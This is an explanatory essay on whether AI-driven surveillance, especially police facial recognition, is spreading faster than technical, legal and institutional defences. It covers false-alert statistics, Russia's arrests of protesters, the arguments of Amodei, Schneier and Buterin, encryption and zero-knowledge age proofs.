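# Whether AI surveillance will spread faster than the defences against it, and how urgent that makes the defences

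## The technologies on each side and how they work

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, track people's movements and sift through what they write and say. Technical tools, laws and institutions that could prevent abuse of this surveillance are also spreading. The question is which will spread faster, and how urgent that makes work on the defences.

### Surveillance as a chain of four steps

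Surveillance has four steps: collecting a record, such as a video or a message; identifying the person in it; interpreting what that person is doing; and acting on the result. For a long time, the cost of human labour limited the later steps. A city that could afford more cameras still had to pay people to watch the footage. AI lowers the labour cost by a different amount at each step.

AI changes collection least, because the cameras and phones were already there. It has more effect on how much use the police can make of other people's recordings. *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025) quotes Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who says police surveillance is no longer about where the police "choose to put up their cameras" but about what they do with everyone else's images. Some newer equipment also automates part of the watching.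 The American defence company Anduril has supplied towers on the south-east coast of England that use algorithms to detect and track people.

At the identification step, facial recognition does the work of a witness or an officer with a book of photographs.

Computers have long been able to log where a phone goes, whom its owner calls and what its owner buys, but interpretation used to need human analysts. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay on the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argues that AI adds the ability to analyse the contents of messages and answer complicated questions about a person's whereabouts. Video analysis is changing in a similar way. Walker reports that customers of the security company Genetec ask for software that makes a first pass through hours of footage to find, for example, an unattended bag. Genetec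 blocks searches for words such as "suspicious", on the grounds that the results would reveal only the algorithm's bias.

The last step, acting on a match, can also run without people. According to Schneier on Security, a camera system recognised a Chinese debtor, Lao Duan, at a Beijing intersection, and a nearby billboard then displayed his name and citizen number with a message calling him untrustworthy. British police still use people for this step. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces, an operator assesses each alert and passes it to an officer on the street, who decides whether to approach the person. This limits how many people a force can stop in a day, however many faces its cameras scan.

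### From a face to a match

Facial recognition begins with a detector, a program that finds each face in a picture and marks a few landmarks on it. Software then crops and straightens the face to a standard size, and a neural network g turns the resulting picture x into a face embedding g(x), a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in space. The embeddings of two pictures should be close together if they show the same person and far apart if they don't. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes a typical system that reduces about 2 million pixel values in the street scene to 12,544 pixels in the straightened face, then to 512 numbers in the embedding, and finally to one similarity score.

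The classic account of how a network learns to do this comes from three Google researchers, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*. They trained theirs on triplets of pictures: an anchor a, a second picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until, for as many triplets as possible,

‖g(a) − g(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖g(a) − g(n)‖²

The squared distance to the stranger must exceed the squared distance to the same person by at least 0.2. The training set held more than 100 million face pictures of about 8 million people, and the researchers tested the network on people who were not in that set. A network that has learned to compare faces in general needs only one photograph, and no retraining, when the police add a name to their list.

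A threshold then determines what counts as a match. Some systems measure the distance d between two embeddings, and others measure their cosine similarity S, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Most software scales every embedding to length 1, which makes the two measures equivalent (d² = 2 − 2S). Thresholds vary widely. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera system for cities, uses a similarity of 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72. Some British police systems use 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. These thresholds don't show which system is strictest, because each network arranges faces differently in its embedding space.

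None of this takes much computing or expertise. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system in which one call to a ready-made package finds every face in a frame, produces the embeddings and estimates age and gender. *City Sentinel* stores each embedding in about 2 kilobytes. At that size, the more than 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database would take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. *Drishti* searches 50,000 stored faces in under two milliseconds.

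Live facial recognition is one of the two main ways police use the method. It compares passers-by with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. The software has to detect and embed every face before it can check whether the face is on the list. Sampson, who is also a director of a facial recognition company, told Walker that the cameras do not see bystanders who are not on the list, but that cannot be right as a description of the technology. Police systems delete the images of people who match nobody, as POST explains, but the operator chose that rule and could change it.

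Retrospective facial recognition takes a face from a stored photo or video and searches for it in a database after the event. The British system returns a list of the most similar faces, and an operator checks them. The list has a top entry even when the culprit is not in the database, so accuracy depends heavily on the operator's check. According to POST, the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The database can also include people without a police record. In 2024 it emerged that forces had been searching passport photographs, which cover more than 45 million people. Sampson considers retrospective matching much more widespread than live matching and probably more intrusive. Some forces also give officers a phone app that checks the face of a person in front of them.

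### Thresholds and false alerts

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts and misses more of the people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured the trade-off for one product that British police use. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked among the crowd past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about 4,000 times in all. The laboratory ran the recorded video against a watchlist of 180,000 faces and calculated the results for a list of 18,000.

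| Threshold | Share of watchlisted people found | False alerts, 180,000 faces on list | False alerts expected, 18,000 faces on list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none | under 1 in 20,000 |

Each face on the list is one more chance of a lookalike, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts, which is the basis for the last column.

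The figures at the higher thresholds rest on very few false alerts. At 55 there were seven, from three volunteers. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting and judged the system equitable there, but a difference would have been hard to detect from seven alerts. At 50, with the longest list, the system wrongly flagged Black women on 2.67% of their walks and white women on none, and the variation between groups was statistically significant. The Metropolitan Police's figures from London's streets also rest on few alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the force's ten false alerts in a year concerned people from Black ethnic backgrounds, a pattern the force called statistically insignificant.

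Even a low error rate can produce a large share of false alerts, because very few of the people who walk past a camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass, 20 of whom are on the list, and the system detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It would produce 16 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about four in ten alerts would be false.

The proportion of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are. If only 2 of the 100,000 were on the list, the same system would give one or two correct alerts and about 10 false ones. The College of Policing suggests that forces keep false alerts below 1 in 1,000 passers-by. At that limit, a system scanning the original crowd would wrongly flag 100 people and correctly flag 16. The assumed hit rate of 80% may also be generous. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI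 LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that Cambridge University researchers found the Corsight software, at threshold 55, correctly identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. With a hit rate of one half, the original example gives 10 correct alerts and 10 false ones.

London's results have been far better than the example. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and had 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. But two other London trials show that the base rate still matters. In Croydon, fixed street cameras scanned over 470,000 passers-by in six months and led to more than 170 arrests, with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at railway stations, also with one false alert, but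 made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). That false alert was the only alert of any kind in the first 330,000 scans, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The two trials had similarly low false alert rates. The most likely reason for the difference in arrests is that more people on the watchlist walked past the Croydon cameras, though the watchlists and the placing of the cameras may have mattered too.

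A false alert can harm someone even without an arrest. The South East Londoner reported that officers held one man, Thompson, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

da Hora objects to the whole procedure on other grounds. Her argument is that institutions come to treat the embedding as the person's true identity and leave that person no way to contest it, so better accuracy cannot cure the harm. One need not accept all of this to grant a narrower point: a system that made no mistakes would identify every person at a demonstration correctly.

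### What drones add

A drone can fly to a crowd and follow someone home, while a fixed camera records only the people who pass it. London's police plan to use more of both drones and live facial recognition, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that at least one British force has discussed identifying protesters with cameras on drones. The National Police Chiefs' Council says there are no current plans to combine drones with facial recognition, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Facial recognition would probably be less accurate from drones at first, because a drone often has only a distant view from above, whereas the laboratory's volunteers walked towards cameras at street level.

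These British discussions concern cameras, but an armed drone would change the last step of the chain as well. A government that wants to break up a protest by force has so far needed many police officers or soldiers, some of whom may refuse. If a small crew could do it with many armed drones, far fewer people would have to agree. Errors would also become more serious. In the example of 100,000 passers-by, the ten false alerts lead to ten awkward conversations as long as an officer checks each one. Walker raises the possibility that a military device acts on a false positive and kills someone.

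### Protective measures

A protective measure is anything that limits what surveillance can do to people. It may be a technical tool, a law or an institution.

Fawkes, for example, is a technical tool for image cloaking. It slightly alters photos before their owner posts them, so that recognition models trained on them fail to learn the face. People can adopt it individually, without anyone's permission, but it doesn't protect people who have never heard of it.

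Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, with limited exceptions. It covers everyone in the EU at once, but it depends on enforcement. In March 2025 Hungary passed measures that allow facial recognition against petty offences, including attendance at a Pride event. Lawyers at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Walker that none of the exceptions permits this. The government disagreed, and that July the European Commission was still investigating.

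Institutions such as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales handle enforcement. They can look into individual cases and respond to new uses of surveillance, within their powers. In Britain those powers come from general law and codes of practice, because Parliament has not passed an act specifically about facial recognition.

### Four dates that people confuse

A claim that surveillance or protection "has arrived" can refer to the date when a technology becomes possible, when someone sells it, when someone first deploys it, or when it covers enough people to matter. The adoption lag is the time between a tool existing and enough people or institutions using it.

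For live facial recognition in Britain, these dates are years apart. In 2015 Schroff and colleagues reached a record 99.63% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, so 2015 is a reasonable date for "possible", although recognising faces on a street is harder. According to the South East Londoner, 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were still false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. Police forces mostly buy their software from companies, so some product was probably on sale by the first London trial, which Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* dates to 2016. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that operational use in London began only in 2020. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition.

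Whether that is enough to matter depends on the harm. Tracking everyone's movements through a city takes cameras almost everywhere, but a few cameras at a demonstration are enough to frighten people away from it. For that purpose, the fourth date can follow very soon after the third.

Protective measures have the same four dates. Fawkes was free to download, so people began using it almost as soon as it became available in July 2020. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* that it had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. That figure is an upper limit on how many people had installed it by then, and is little guide to how many regularly cloaked their photos. Laws tend to be slow at an earlier stage. The British government's consultation on a legal framework for facial recognition closed in February 2026, about ten years after the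 first trial in London, and a consultation is still some way from an act that police forces must obey.

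## The case that surveillance will get ahead and little time is left

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the fullest cases for urgency, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026 and *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June. Much of it concerns what he calls powerful AI: a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, each able to work alone for days or weeks. Schneier comes to a similar conclusion about surveillance from technology that mostly exists already. Their arguments combine into seven steps:

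1. To repress a population, governments have needed many people: analysts to watch and listen, and officers to act on what the analysts find.
2. AI can do much of this work.
3. Cameras, phones and companies already collect much of the data.
4. Countermeasures work only if the defenders have AI about as powerful as the government's.
5. The public will not have such AI.
6. A lead in AI feeds on itself, so those who fall behind may never catch up.
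7. Protection that comes late may therefore not help.

Steps 1 to 3 would matter even if AI stopped improving today, but steps 4 to 6 depend on powerful AI and are much harder to test.

### Why repression has needed so many people

Conscience is one limit on repression, because autocrats need people to carry out their orders and, as Amodei points out, most people are only willing to be so inhumane.

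The other limit on surveillance is cost. In 2012 the US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated that secretly following someone on foot took five FBI agents, each costing $50 an hour. At $250 an hour, four weeks of this would cost $168,000. Tracking the same person's phone could cost as little as $0.04 an hour, according to Digital Trends' report on their work, or about $27 for the four weeks.

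Those estimates cover only the collection of data, but AI is now making the analysis cheap as well. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say and used to need human listeners. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) writes that once AI does the listening, a government could ask, for example, who has discussed a certain topic in the past month, who told someone to do a certain thing, or who is planning to attend a protest.

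Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in the street without violating the Constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless, because a city that recorded 500,000 hours of talk a day would have needed 62,500 people listening for eight hours each. AI could transcribe and interpret all the recordings and estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

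The street example also shows where the third step is weak, because few cities have microphones on every corner. But data on phones and purchases exists, and American agencies can buy much of it from private companies and analyse it in bulk, a loophole that Amodei wants Congress to close. Timing matters too, because a government can search stored data years later with tools that did not exist when it was collected. A protective measure introduced in the meantime does not protect records the government has already copied.

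Phone tracking was already very cheap in 2014, yet the United States did not become a police state. So cost cannot be the only restraint on surveillance, although it may be the one disappearing fastest.

### What automation could add

Amodei lists four tools that powerful AI could give an autocrat:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions of armed drones could follow every citizen, with no soldiers who might refuse an order.
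- **Surveillance.** AI that could break into any computer could read the world's electronic communications. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **Propaganda.** A personal AI assistant that got to know someone over several years could gradually change that person's opinions.
- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck" could plan how to use the other three.

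He accepts that democracies have legitimate uses for the weapons and the advice, but rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. None of the four existed in this form when he wrote, and he noted that most of the weapons used in Ukraine were not fully autonomous.

Schneier's July 2026 essay describes a system that would work like an automated speed camera but could enforce any rule. It would notice someone littering or jaywalking, identify them, and notify and fine them immediately. No officer would have to visit anyone, so a shortage of officers would no longer protect people from the enforcement of minor rules.

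Schneier worries most about how automatic enforcement would affect people who have not been fined. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Public opinion changed first and the law followed, which was possible only because a counterculture was already breaking the law. If automatic enforcement deterred such people, the movement that might later get a bad law repealed would never form. These changes happened despite police surveillance, but Schneier considers the FBI's old wiretaps, informants and paper index cards archaic by comparison. His claim that social progress would become "impossible" is a strong prediction.

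### Russia's delayed arrests

Russia shows that a government can track down protesters with facial recognition and ordinary police. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, said in a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and AI to work out who took part, and knock on the participants' doors days, weeks or months later. He thinks this is possible only because of facial recognition and mass surveillance.

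On 21 April 2021 thousands of people in Moscow rallied for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police arrested only about 60 people that day, compared with about 1,000 at similar rallies in January, according to Meduza's *Hard knocks* (2021). But within days police had gone to the homes of dozens of people who had attended, according to Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021).

The most detailed count comes from *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info. The group recorded at least 454 delayed detentions in 2021, 363 of them over the April rally. Some prosecutions began two days after a protest and others more than five months after. Police software matched the activist Dmitry Ivanov with 77.87% similarity, although he was wearing a medical mask. In an earlier case, in August 2019, police arrested a lone demonstrator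 at a Moscow underground station days after finding photographs and a video of him on Telegram. He said officers told him the underground's facial recognition cameras had identified him, according to a European Court of Human Rights judgment on lagen.nu.

Buterin overstates the role of facial recognition. OVD-Info had already counted 219 delayed detentions in 2018, mostly isolated cases, and in earlier years police had usually gone after journalists and activists they knew by sight. The restraint in April 2021 also had other causes. The January arrests had overcrowded the detention centres, and Meduza's sources said the Kremlin did not want scenes of violence to distract from President Putin's speech the same day.

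AI had made it much easier to identify people, but part of the human limit remained, because the police still needed officers, courts and cells to punish them. By the official count, about 6,000 people took part in Moscow. Even if all 363 detentions had taken place there, they would equal only 6% of the crowd, and the share would be smaller if the official count was too low, as such counts often are.

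A government may not need to punish many people, though. A lawyer for OVD-Info told Meduza that visits to randomly chosen protesters demoralise the public more than beatings and arrests at the protest itself. The technology may also make officers less likely to refuse orders on moral grounds, because it's hard to object to an order without knowing what it is for. One officer who came to a journalist's flat admitted that he did not know why his superiors had sent him.

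In 2022 the police also began stopping people before they could protest. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* cites OVD-Info's count of at least 141 preventive detentions that year. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro, and all but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Officers reached them within seconds or minutes. One man was on his way to the theatre with his wife and children. None of the 29 faced charges.

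Russia has also reused data for new purposes. A woman flagged by the metro's facial recognition system during the 2022 military draft said it had used a photograph police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). The method has spread to more regions too. In 2021 Meduza found that it was limited to places with facial recognition systems. Police in Tomsk used it, while those in the neighbouring Kemerovo region made no arrests after the January protests. The supplier NtechLab said its system was running in 60 Russian regions by October 2023, up from five in 2021, VSquare reported. Before Navalny's funeral in 2024, the authorities installed new cameras around the church and cemetery, and police later traced mourners to their homes, according to TechSpot.

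Recent events suggest that these methods have not replaced the older ones. In October 2026 police detained 65 people on the spot at an authorised Communist Party rally in Moscow, according to the organisers. A student who marched there told Meduza that an informer had walked among the marchers and pointed people out to the police (*Young anti-war protesters turn a sanctioned Communist Party rally in Moscow*, 2026). Nine years after Moscow launched its facial recognition network, the fear of identification still did not stop some young people from coming to chant slogans that the organisers had not approved.

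### Whether every defence needs equally powerful AI

Amodei argues that defences will keep up with the threats only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. Drones can fight drones, and better cyberdefence can answer better cyberattacks, but he thinks the outcome depends on how much AI each side has. He is probably right about drones, because the side with more and better drones tends to win.

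Encryption is a counterexample. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A phone with the key can encrypt a message almost instantly, while an attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. A person with a cheap phone can therefore keep a secret from a government with enormous computing power. More computing power alone would not break the cipher, though powerful AI might discover a mathematical flaw in it.

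The usual reply is that an attacker can read messages without breaking the encryption. Both phones in a conversation have to show the message to their owners, so anyone who controls either phone can read it. Schneier notes that companies such as NSO Group already sell governments spyware for breaking into phones. Police can also pressure the owner to unlock the phone. In November 2026 a court in Tatarstan fined an opposition politician 2,000 rubles for refusing to unlock her phone for police at a railway station, according to The Moscow Times' *Opposition Politician Yulia Galyamina Fined $24 Over Phone Check Refusal* (2026).

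This reply is correct, but encryption is still useful. Police who need a password have to send officers to stop people one at a time and demand it. A government that wants to read everyone's encrypted messages has to break into everyone's phone, which is currently expensive and risks exposing its methods. Amodei's argument depends on AI making such break-ins cheap enough to carry out on whole populations, which he expects powerful AI to be able to do. In a footnote he allows that attack and defence may be fairly balanced in cybersecurity, but he thinks the country with the most powerful AI would win anyway.

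People who lack powerful AI will not necessarily be defenceless against surveillance. If a phone's manufacturer has such AI and uses it to repair flaws before a government finds them, every customer benefits. But this protection depends on the manufacturer, and a government may be able to order a company within its reach to leave a flaw open.

Public access to AI is also partly a matter of choice. In January Amodei wrote that populations would not have powerful AI to defend themselves with. In June he proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. Even with this right, people would struggle to hide from a street camera. Encryption protects the content of messages, but it doesn't hide faces and usually leaves a phone's location visible to the network. Schneier describes how software could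 find secret meetings by searching for pairs of phones that approach each other, switch off, and move apart an hour later.

Laws are another exception to Amodei's rule. He recommends civil liberties legislation and an international taboo on the worst abuses, and neither requires AI that can match the government's. His rule holds best for direct contests between machines, and much less well for courts and legislatures that the government still obeys.

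The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI could compromise any computer in the world and make sense of everything on it, surveillance should be "rather far down" the list of worries. Such an AI could do so much else that a government might not need to spy on its opponents to defeat them. Amodei's argument therefore becomes less specific to surveillance the more capable he assumes the AI to be.

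### What a lead in AI is worth

Amodei's sixth step is that each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. Buterin explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a small lead becomes a large one if AI systems grow faster than exponentially, whereas the ratio between two systems stays the same if both grow exponentially at the same rate.

A simple model shows how. Let x be a country's ability in AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

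dx/dt = x²

so that a more capable AI also improves faster in proportion to its size. One country starts at 1.1 and another at 1. The leader's advantage is 10% at the beginning, 22% at time 0.5 and 83% at time 0.8. At time 0.9 the leader is 11 times as capable. Yet the follower is never more than 0.09 units of time behind. The delay stays the same, but the leader can do more and more within it. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

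Real growth cannot follow this equation for long, because the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Shortages of chips, electricity or data could slow the leader and let others catch up. Buterin raises the possibility of such growth as a reason to doubt that rivals will stay close together, but he doesn't claim to know that they won't.

This step matters less for domestic surveillance, because a government does not have to be ahead of other countries to spy on its own citizens, who start with far less computing power than any state. Amodei himself says that several powers could hold each other in check while each one represses its own population.

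Mowshowitz thinks democracy has done well partly because states needed their people as workers, soldiers and sources of new ideas. If AI takes over those roles, citizens lose their leverage even in a country with no secret police. On this view, limits on surveillance would deal with only part of the problem.

### How little time there is, and who says so

In January Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer, and that many of its effects on society could take a few years more. In his June essay he added that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to surpassing human experts. He worries that even the first steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

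Amodei did not always want binding laws quickly. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic feared that detailed rules would miss the real dangers, so it asked for transparency instead. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to control it easily. By June 2026 he saw a "window of opportunity", because he thought that the dangers had become clear and that the public's hostility to unregulated AI had made politicians unusually willing to act.

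Amodei's main evidence for the window concerns hacking rather than surveillance. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. A legislator frightened by that model may well vote for safety tests on AI companies, but may be much less eager to restrict the police, who want to use AI themselves. The window for limits on surveillance could be narrower than the one Amodei describes, or may not have opened yet.

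Mowshowitz, who is generally more worried about AI than Amodei, gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A later date would leave more time to prepare for autonomous drones and mass break-ins, but it would not help people in Moscow, where the police needed only cameras, facial recognition software and photographs from old passports.

Amodei also has a financial interest in how governments respond. At the time of the January essay, Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would hurt its competitors. But The Decoder's complaint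 is that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy in the United States. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the dangers, behind China, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres, a ranking Mowshowitz calls "curious".

These interests are a good reason to check Amodei's forecasts, but they do not explain the whole argument. Schneier, who sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned about AI and spying since 2023. He is gloomier than Amodei about what legislatures have achieved, writing in *AI and Spying* that "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance". That overlooks the European Union's restrictions on live facial recognition. By July he was arguing that bans and privacy laws could still prevent the worst.

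Even people who want to build defences accept that some could come too late. Buterin told 80,000 Hours it was a "fair critique" that the defensive technologies on his list matter enormously if the dangerous period is 50 years away, but that nobody could finish them in five years. His own estimates ranged from five years to 500, so he thought it worth doing some work for every case.

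## The case for speeding up protective technology

Buterin shares much of Amodei's fear of AI surveillance, but his main response is to build defences faster. He named this approach d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), he defines it as building technology that shifts the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to central authorities.

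Buterin's worry about surveillance starts from the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Even a despot had limited attention and had to rely on local officials, so opponents could always find somewhere to hide and regroup. When Buterin wrote the first essay, OpenAI's 500 employees were serving over 100 million customers. He feared that similar tools would let 500 people, or even five, control a country and leave their opponents nowhere to hide.

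### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that societies should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the principle in a 2022 Oxford paper that Buterin credits. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For surveillance, examples of each might be a camera that blurs faces before it stores the video, an encrypted messenger, and an age check that needs no identity document.

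Buterin turned this into advice for engineers. He thought the AI safety movement mostly told developers to stop, whereas d/acc gave them something to build and perhaps sell. In 2023 he said little about how to slow the dangerous technologies.

Buterin's evidence that people can steer technology comes from the environment. He argues that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only if people make a deliberate effort, as they did with air pollution and the ozone layer. The ozone layer is an odd example to use in a case for building technology, because its recovery depended on a treaty that restricted the chemicals damaging it. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, similarly argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that progress sometimes means giving up a technology.

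### Why a central protector can become the danger

One way to protect people from dangerous technology would be to watch everybody. Bostrom described a thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin cites it as an example of defence without decentralisation. He objects that the people at the centre are often the source of the danger, and that nobody else could then resist them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that anyone who would trust their own government with so much power should imagine giving it to a major government picked at random.

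Buterin also thinks easy defence makes free politics easier. Switzerland can leave much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, if computers were more secure, governments would have less reason to violate people's privacy to catch individual hackers. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls this choosing to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves.

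Buterin's Twitter followers seem to agree with him about central control. In all nine polls, a majority said they would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by a decade than monopolised by a single group. But Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so the result is not surprising.

Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably separate defensive technologies from offensive ones, since many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Live facial recognition is similarly hard to classify, because a system that protects the public by finding a murderer can also threaten it by finding a protester. Buterin offers a usable test, which is whether a technology keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. Encryption passes this test, although it also protects criminals, but police facial recognition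 fails because its effect depends on who writes the watchlist.

Decentralised tools can still leave most people dependent on a few. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, as Nielsen notes, but hardly anyone has the skill and time. Buterin's later writing looks beyond state power. In a December 2025 essay he named the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three forces that people fear becoming too strong, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. Miller (2026) reports in *Ethereum's Future* that by 2026 Buterin was promoting "sanctuary technologies", meant to protect people from both government and corporate surveillance.

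### Encryption

In 2023 Buterin hoped for a compromise that the economist David Friedman had predicted, in which surveillance would increase in the physical world but cryptography would keep the online world private. He thought this outcome was far from guaranteed. Most of the tools he favours are for protecting privacy online.

End-to-end encryption prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, even the company that carries it. How much else stays private depends on the app. According to Coinlive, Signal encrypts every chat end-to-end by default and stores very little metadata (information such as who wrote to whom and when). Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in optional "secret chats" and keeps messages and metadata on its servers, where a government could demand or steal them.

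A government can also require messages to be scanned before they are encrypted. The European Union's Chat Control proposal originally included such scanning for abusive material, according to ZeroHedge (2026). Such a scanner doesn't break the encryption, but it reports any material on its list, and whoever controls the list could later add political material.

### Proving one's age without giving a name

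A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a website has to keep out people under 18. If it asks for a passport scan, it learns the visitor's name and exact date of birth when all it needed was a yes or no. Many passports contain a chip with these details and the government's digital signature, a number that only the government could have produced for exactly those details. On 5 December 2026, a zero-knowledge check could work like this:

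1. The visitor's phone reads the details m and the signature σ from the chip.
2. The website sends the phone a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The phone computes a proof of the statement "I know details m and a valid government signature σ on them, and the date of birth in m is no later than 5 December 2008".
4. The website checks the proof with the government's public key. It never receives m or σ, though it may learn which country issued the passport.

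An older and simpler proof, by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how this is possible. Alice knows a secret number x. Everyone knows a large prime p, a number g and the value y = gˣ, where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by p. Working back from y to x would take far too long. Alice picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The checker replies with a random number c, Alice answers with z = r + cx, and the checker tests whether

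gᶻ = t · yᶜ

Both sides equal g to the power r + cx, so Alice passes. An impostor could prepare t to suit one guess at c, but could not answer two different challenges for the same t, because anyone with correct answers z₁ and z₂ to challenges c₁ and c₂ could calculate x = (z₁ − z₂)/(c₁ − c₂). A single answer reveals nothing about x, because the random r masks it. Passport proofs need more complex mathematics, since they must cover a signature check and a comparison of dates.

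The age proof shows only that the phone has access to an adult's passport data, so a teenager might pass by borrowing a parent's passport. The website also still sees the visitor's internet address and whatever the visitor does next.

Many website operators also want to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. In *Vitalik* (2025), a translated essay on digital identity, Buterin describes how zero-knowledge systems do this. The phone stores a secret s, and a public registry stores H(s), a scrambled version from which nobody can recover s. For each app, the phone computes a separate identifier, H(s, app name), and proves that it comes from some secret in the registry. A person always gets the same identifier on a given app, but the identifiers don't reveal that two apps share a user. World ID, a system of this kind based on iris scans, had passed 10 million users by mid-2025.

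Buterin thinks such systems could reduce people's anonymity. Today one person can easily open about five Google accounts and use some of them under other names. A strict rule of one identifier per app would limit that person to one. A government that forces someone to reveal s, the secret used to compute their identifiers, could also recompute the identifier for every app and find all of that person's accounts. The United States already asks visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts.

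Buterin, quoted by Biometric Update, says the risks come "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property". He would prefer several competing identity systems, with each extra identity harder to obtain than the last. A simple age check does not need a permanent identifier, so a law that required only proof of age could avoid the problem.

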